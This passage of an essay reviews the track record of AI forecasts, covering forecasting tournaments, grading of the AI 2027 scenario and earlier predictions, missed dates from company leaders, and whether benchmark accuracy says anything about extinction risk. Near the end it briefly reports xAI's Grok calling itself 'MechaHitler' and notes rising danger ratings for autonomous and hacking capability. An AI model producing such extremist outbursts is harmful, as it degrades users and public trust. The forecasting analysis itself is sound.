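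Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The questions suited these rules, since many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. For questions a few years ahead, these results support using trend lines, as METR and the AI Futures Project do, but they don't help forecasters choose between two trends that fit the same data.

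### Forecasts made since 2024

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, had to make that choice in early 2025. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. In October 2026 he compared his forecasts with other people's. These were some of the results:

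| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (December 2024): AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd (August 2025): best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: METR's time horizon for 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
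| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Reading a company leader's "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have worked well. Todd's own FrontierMath forecast was higher than most people's but still far too low.

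He also thought he had misread benchmark scores. On a trend that grows by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will guess far too low.

The mathematics forecast was the biggest miss. Its median was 2054, but a median alone doesn't show how unlikely 2026 was. The example respondent in the survey section had a curve that reached 50% after 30 years, the same wait as from 2024 to 2054. That curve implies only about a 0.4% chance within the first 21 months. The researchers' combined curve would give a higher chance, because it includes a minority who expected AI to succeed early.

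Forecasters who followed AI closely also missed it. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In summer 2026, months before it happened, the superforecasters still gave it a 5% chance of happening that year. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted rapid progress in mathematics, a forecast the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

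AI researchers haven't always expected progress to be too slow, though. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey after ChatGPT came out, and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right". Ajeya Cotra thought language models had surprised most experts, and in *Language models surprised us* she gives the example of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had expected anything resembling a human mind to take hundreds of years. She also points out that machine learning researchers rarely put predictions on record. Their reputation as forecasters therefore depends on a few surveys and on remarks that journalists happened to collect.

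People close to the forecasting community did better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 volunteers predicted that year's progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

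| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

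Revenue was the surprise, as respondents underestimated it. Some also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of their revenue ranges did. Part of the error arose because the survey gave an outdated starting figure for OpenAI's revenue. Epoch AI estimates that even with the right figure, people who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19 billion.

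### Grading the scenarios

*AI 2027* contains many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, checked its progress ten months after its release in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each prediction, they estimated how fast the real world was moving compared with the story. If a measure reaches some level after six months in the story but takes twelve in reality, the pace is 50%.

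They graded 15 predictions this way, seven of them about computing power. The mean pace across all 15 was 75%, and the median was 84%. They were mainly unsure what AI could do with a given amount of computing power, so they didn't want computing power to count for almost half the result. They combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. They summarised this as about 65%.

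Individual measures varied widely around the headline result. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. In mid-2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the story. Whether METR's time horizon was on schedule depends on the comparison. It was growing at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the authors' original model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve they had shared with the public, which contained an error.

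Later data raised the overall figure to about 75% in July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70% to 90% in August. To turn a pace into dates:

1. The story was published in April 2025. Its "takeoff", from full automation of coding to superintelligence, lasts from the start of 2027 to the end, or from about 21 to 33 months after publication.
2. At 65% of the pace, these waits become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff runs from December 2027 to mid-2029.
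3. At 75%, they become 28 and 44 months, and it runs from August 2027 to December 2028.

Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the first of these ranges to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly.

This calculation assumes that the pace of ordinary progress in 2025 also applies to the takeoff. A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* contains two stories. In the first, which runs until early 2027, AI improves much as it has been, and in the second it suddenly learns to do most office work. Only the first story has been tested so far. Lifland thinks evidence about the second will appear before superhuman AI does, but worries that people will overlook it because it may not be obvious.

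The measure most relevant to the second story is how much AI speeds up AI research, and in February it was advancing at only 17% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts called this the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that the speed-up was growing about as fast as he had expected, but from a lower starting point, because he now thought he had overestimated it in early 2025. Nine months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the story. Such a quick change from far behind to well ahead shows that the measure partly reflects changing guesses.

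The AI 2027 team didn't grade itself especially leniently. An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had put progress in autumn 2025 only about a month behind the story, which is about 83% of the predicted pace over six months. But predictions made in words left more room for leniency. The story had AIs in 2025 that "function more like employees", and the team graded this passage as fairly accurate. Sam Altman had made a similar, though not identical, prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts his as a miss.

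Somebody else graded Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covers 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of predictions that were fully correct fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The grader thought the overall pace of progress in the story was accurate. The scores were subjective, and *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* acknowledges that several changed after the grader shared them with Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. Even so, more than half of the predictions were fully correct, and Kokotajlo wrote them over a year before ChatGPT was released. His clearest failure was the prediction about AI propaganda.

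Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays have a mixed record. He predicted that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and when *How did Leopold do* assessed him that spring, the best figure was $60 billion. Almost everyone else's revenue forecasts were too low. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely downloadable models would fall far behind, when by the scorecard's estimate they were only about three to six months behind. This weakens his case for a national race, because locking down American laboratories protects less of a lead if anyone can download a model nearly as good.

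### One wrong number in the biological anchors model

The inputs to Cotra's 2020 model can be checked against what happened, although it had no scenario to grade. According to Scott Alexander, quoted by a reader discussing *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. He said they were badly wrong about algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% they expected.

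In the simplified calculation for the short-horizon anchor, correcting this one input moves the date when the training run becomes affordable by almost eight years. With Cotra's inputs, that date was mid-2035. At 200% a year, algorithms supply 1.6 doublings annually instead of 0.33. The gap at the start of 2025 is then a factor of about 100 instead of 7,900, and it closes at 2.5 doublings a year, so the run becomes affordable around September 2027. This estimate ignores the limit Cotra put on total improvement.

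Alexander traced the error to the image-recognition study behind Cotra's figure. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that task, while the most advanced AI still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra had said she was least certain about this input. Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late, but he had argued that comparisons with the brain were useless, and this error did not come from those comparisons.

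### Dates that came too soon

Company leaders have made the most obvious mistakes in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026, and four had failed. One was Altman's. The others were Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so their 20% success rate isn't typical of forecasts in general.

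In 2025, a commenter on Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Amodei had predicted something like AGI within two to three years, and 20 months later was still predicting it within two to three years. The commenter added that Musk had promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year since 2015.

Todd judges company leaders more kindly partly because he scores predictions differently. A prediction that comes true six months late counts as a miss if predictions are scored only as hits or misses, but it can still help someone plan for the next few years. This doesn't excuse Musk's predictions about self-driving cars or Hinton's about radiologists, who were still at work five years after his deadline.

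The intellectual ancestors of today's forecasters were wrong by much more. All of Good's dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, though 2030, the later limit he gave, hasn't passed. In 2017, Ord collected forecasts from eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of whom had a median of 2024. The community's record looks much better measured from 2020 than from 1965.

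### Have "the AI people" been right?

*The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026) makes the best-known case for trusting this community. Dylan Matthews, then a journalist, went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 and wrote that the movement's interest in AI was a mistake. He now thinks he was wrong. He had assumed that computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for AI if it were going to matter so much, but they turned out to be worse at predicting the future than he had believed. He now works for Coefficient Giving, the funder whose judgement he praises.

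He claims only that people who expected AI to become hugely important deserved a hearing when few others took them seriously, not that the community's forecasts are always correct. He also points to recent accuracy. Among the 421 people in the 2025 survey, Ajeya Cotra came third and the forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th.

One reason for doubt is that people choose whom to praise after they know what happened. If twenty fringe groups each make an independent prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and any group that succeeds will look farsighted. This explains a single lucky guess better than it explains Kokotajlo's 35 predictions or Cotra's third place, because people could read those forecasts before the results came in.

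The community also tends to choose the questions. About half of the 2025 survey concerned benchmarks related to automating AI research, which its designers already thought was the most important subject. Forecasters had good data to extrapolate for those benchmarks, and they did worse on revenue and public opinion, where they had less. *AI 2027* was graded by the same people who wrote it, but they published a spreadsheet of the results and chose a lower headline figure than a plain average would have given, so they probably didn't inflate the score deliberately.

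Forecasters can also be right that AI would be important but wrong about when. Cotra's 2020 median for transformative AI was about 2050, and Open Philanthropy used forecasts like hers. Some members of the community expected much earlier dates and some expected later ones, so almost any outcome would have matched someone's forecast. Someone deciding whom to trust in 2026 needs to know which members forecast well, but their records are too short to settle that.

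The evidence about AI's effects on the economy is harder to interpret. Todd, like most other forecasters, had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, economic growth was also unchanged in 2026. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow effects too, so these correct forecasts can't show whose theory is better. However, a Stanford study covered by AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 19% relative to less exposed occupations.

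Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. The main evidence against this is revenue, which has grown faster than either group expected. Second Thoughts replies that revenue is enormous for such a young technology but still small compared with what the benchmark scores seem to imply. Both observations can be true if AI is already worth a great deal to programmers and much less to most other people.

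### From capabilities to catastrophe

People who forecast AI benchmarks well are not necessarily good judges of whether AI will kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted the 2022 participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

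The 2025 survey had a similar result for timelines. People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks related to AI research about as accurately as those who expected it later. Those with later timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI points out that people can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, for example, thought benchmarks were a poor guide to how close AGI was.

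Forecasts of danger have the same problem. Two people might both have given AI a 40% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, even though one thinks advanced AI has a 50% chance of destroying humanity and the other thinks 1%. Because they gave the gold medal the same chance, it isn't evidence for either view over the other. Only an event to which they gave different chances could be.

Forecasters in the 2025 survey estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. They gave 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasters had doubted that AI could give much help to people without expert training. They were already more worried than most, but they still underestimated that risk. But the ratings measure what a model could help a person do, not whether people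 will lose control of it.

It is even harder to grade whether developers have made a model safe. One reader of the *AI 2027* review complained that, unlike coding ability, a model's alignment can't be shown by a test and remains only a claim until something goes wrong. *AI 2027* had predicted that in 2025 there would be no more spontaneous outbursts as extreme as those of some early chatbots. Then Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The review left open whether this contradicted the prediction, because users had provoked some of it.

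*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a research proposal published by the Future of Humanity Institute, attributed stalled debates about long-term risk to the lack of reliable ways to weigh "clashing claims". The tournament results haven't solved that problem, but they allow a rough estimate of how much the superforecasters' mistakes about the speed of AI progress should change their extinction forecasts. In the tournament's follow-up survey, their median for extinction was about four times as high when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. A superforecaster who now accepts that AI is progressing much faster than expected therefore has a reason to raise the estimate about fourfold. The result would still be well below the experts' estimate on the same assumption, and none of the questions answered so far has tested forecasts of what AGI would do once it existed.
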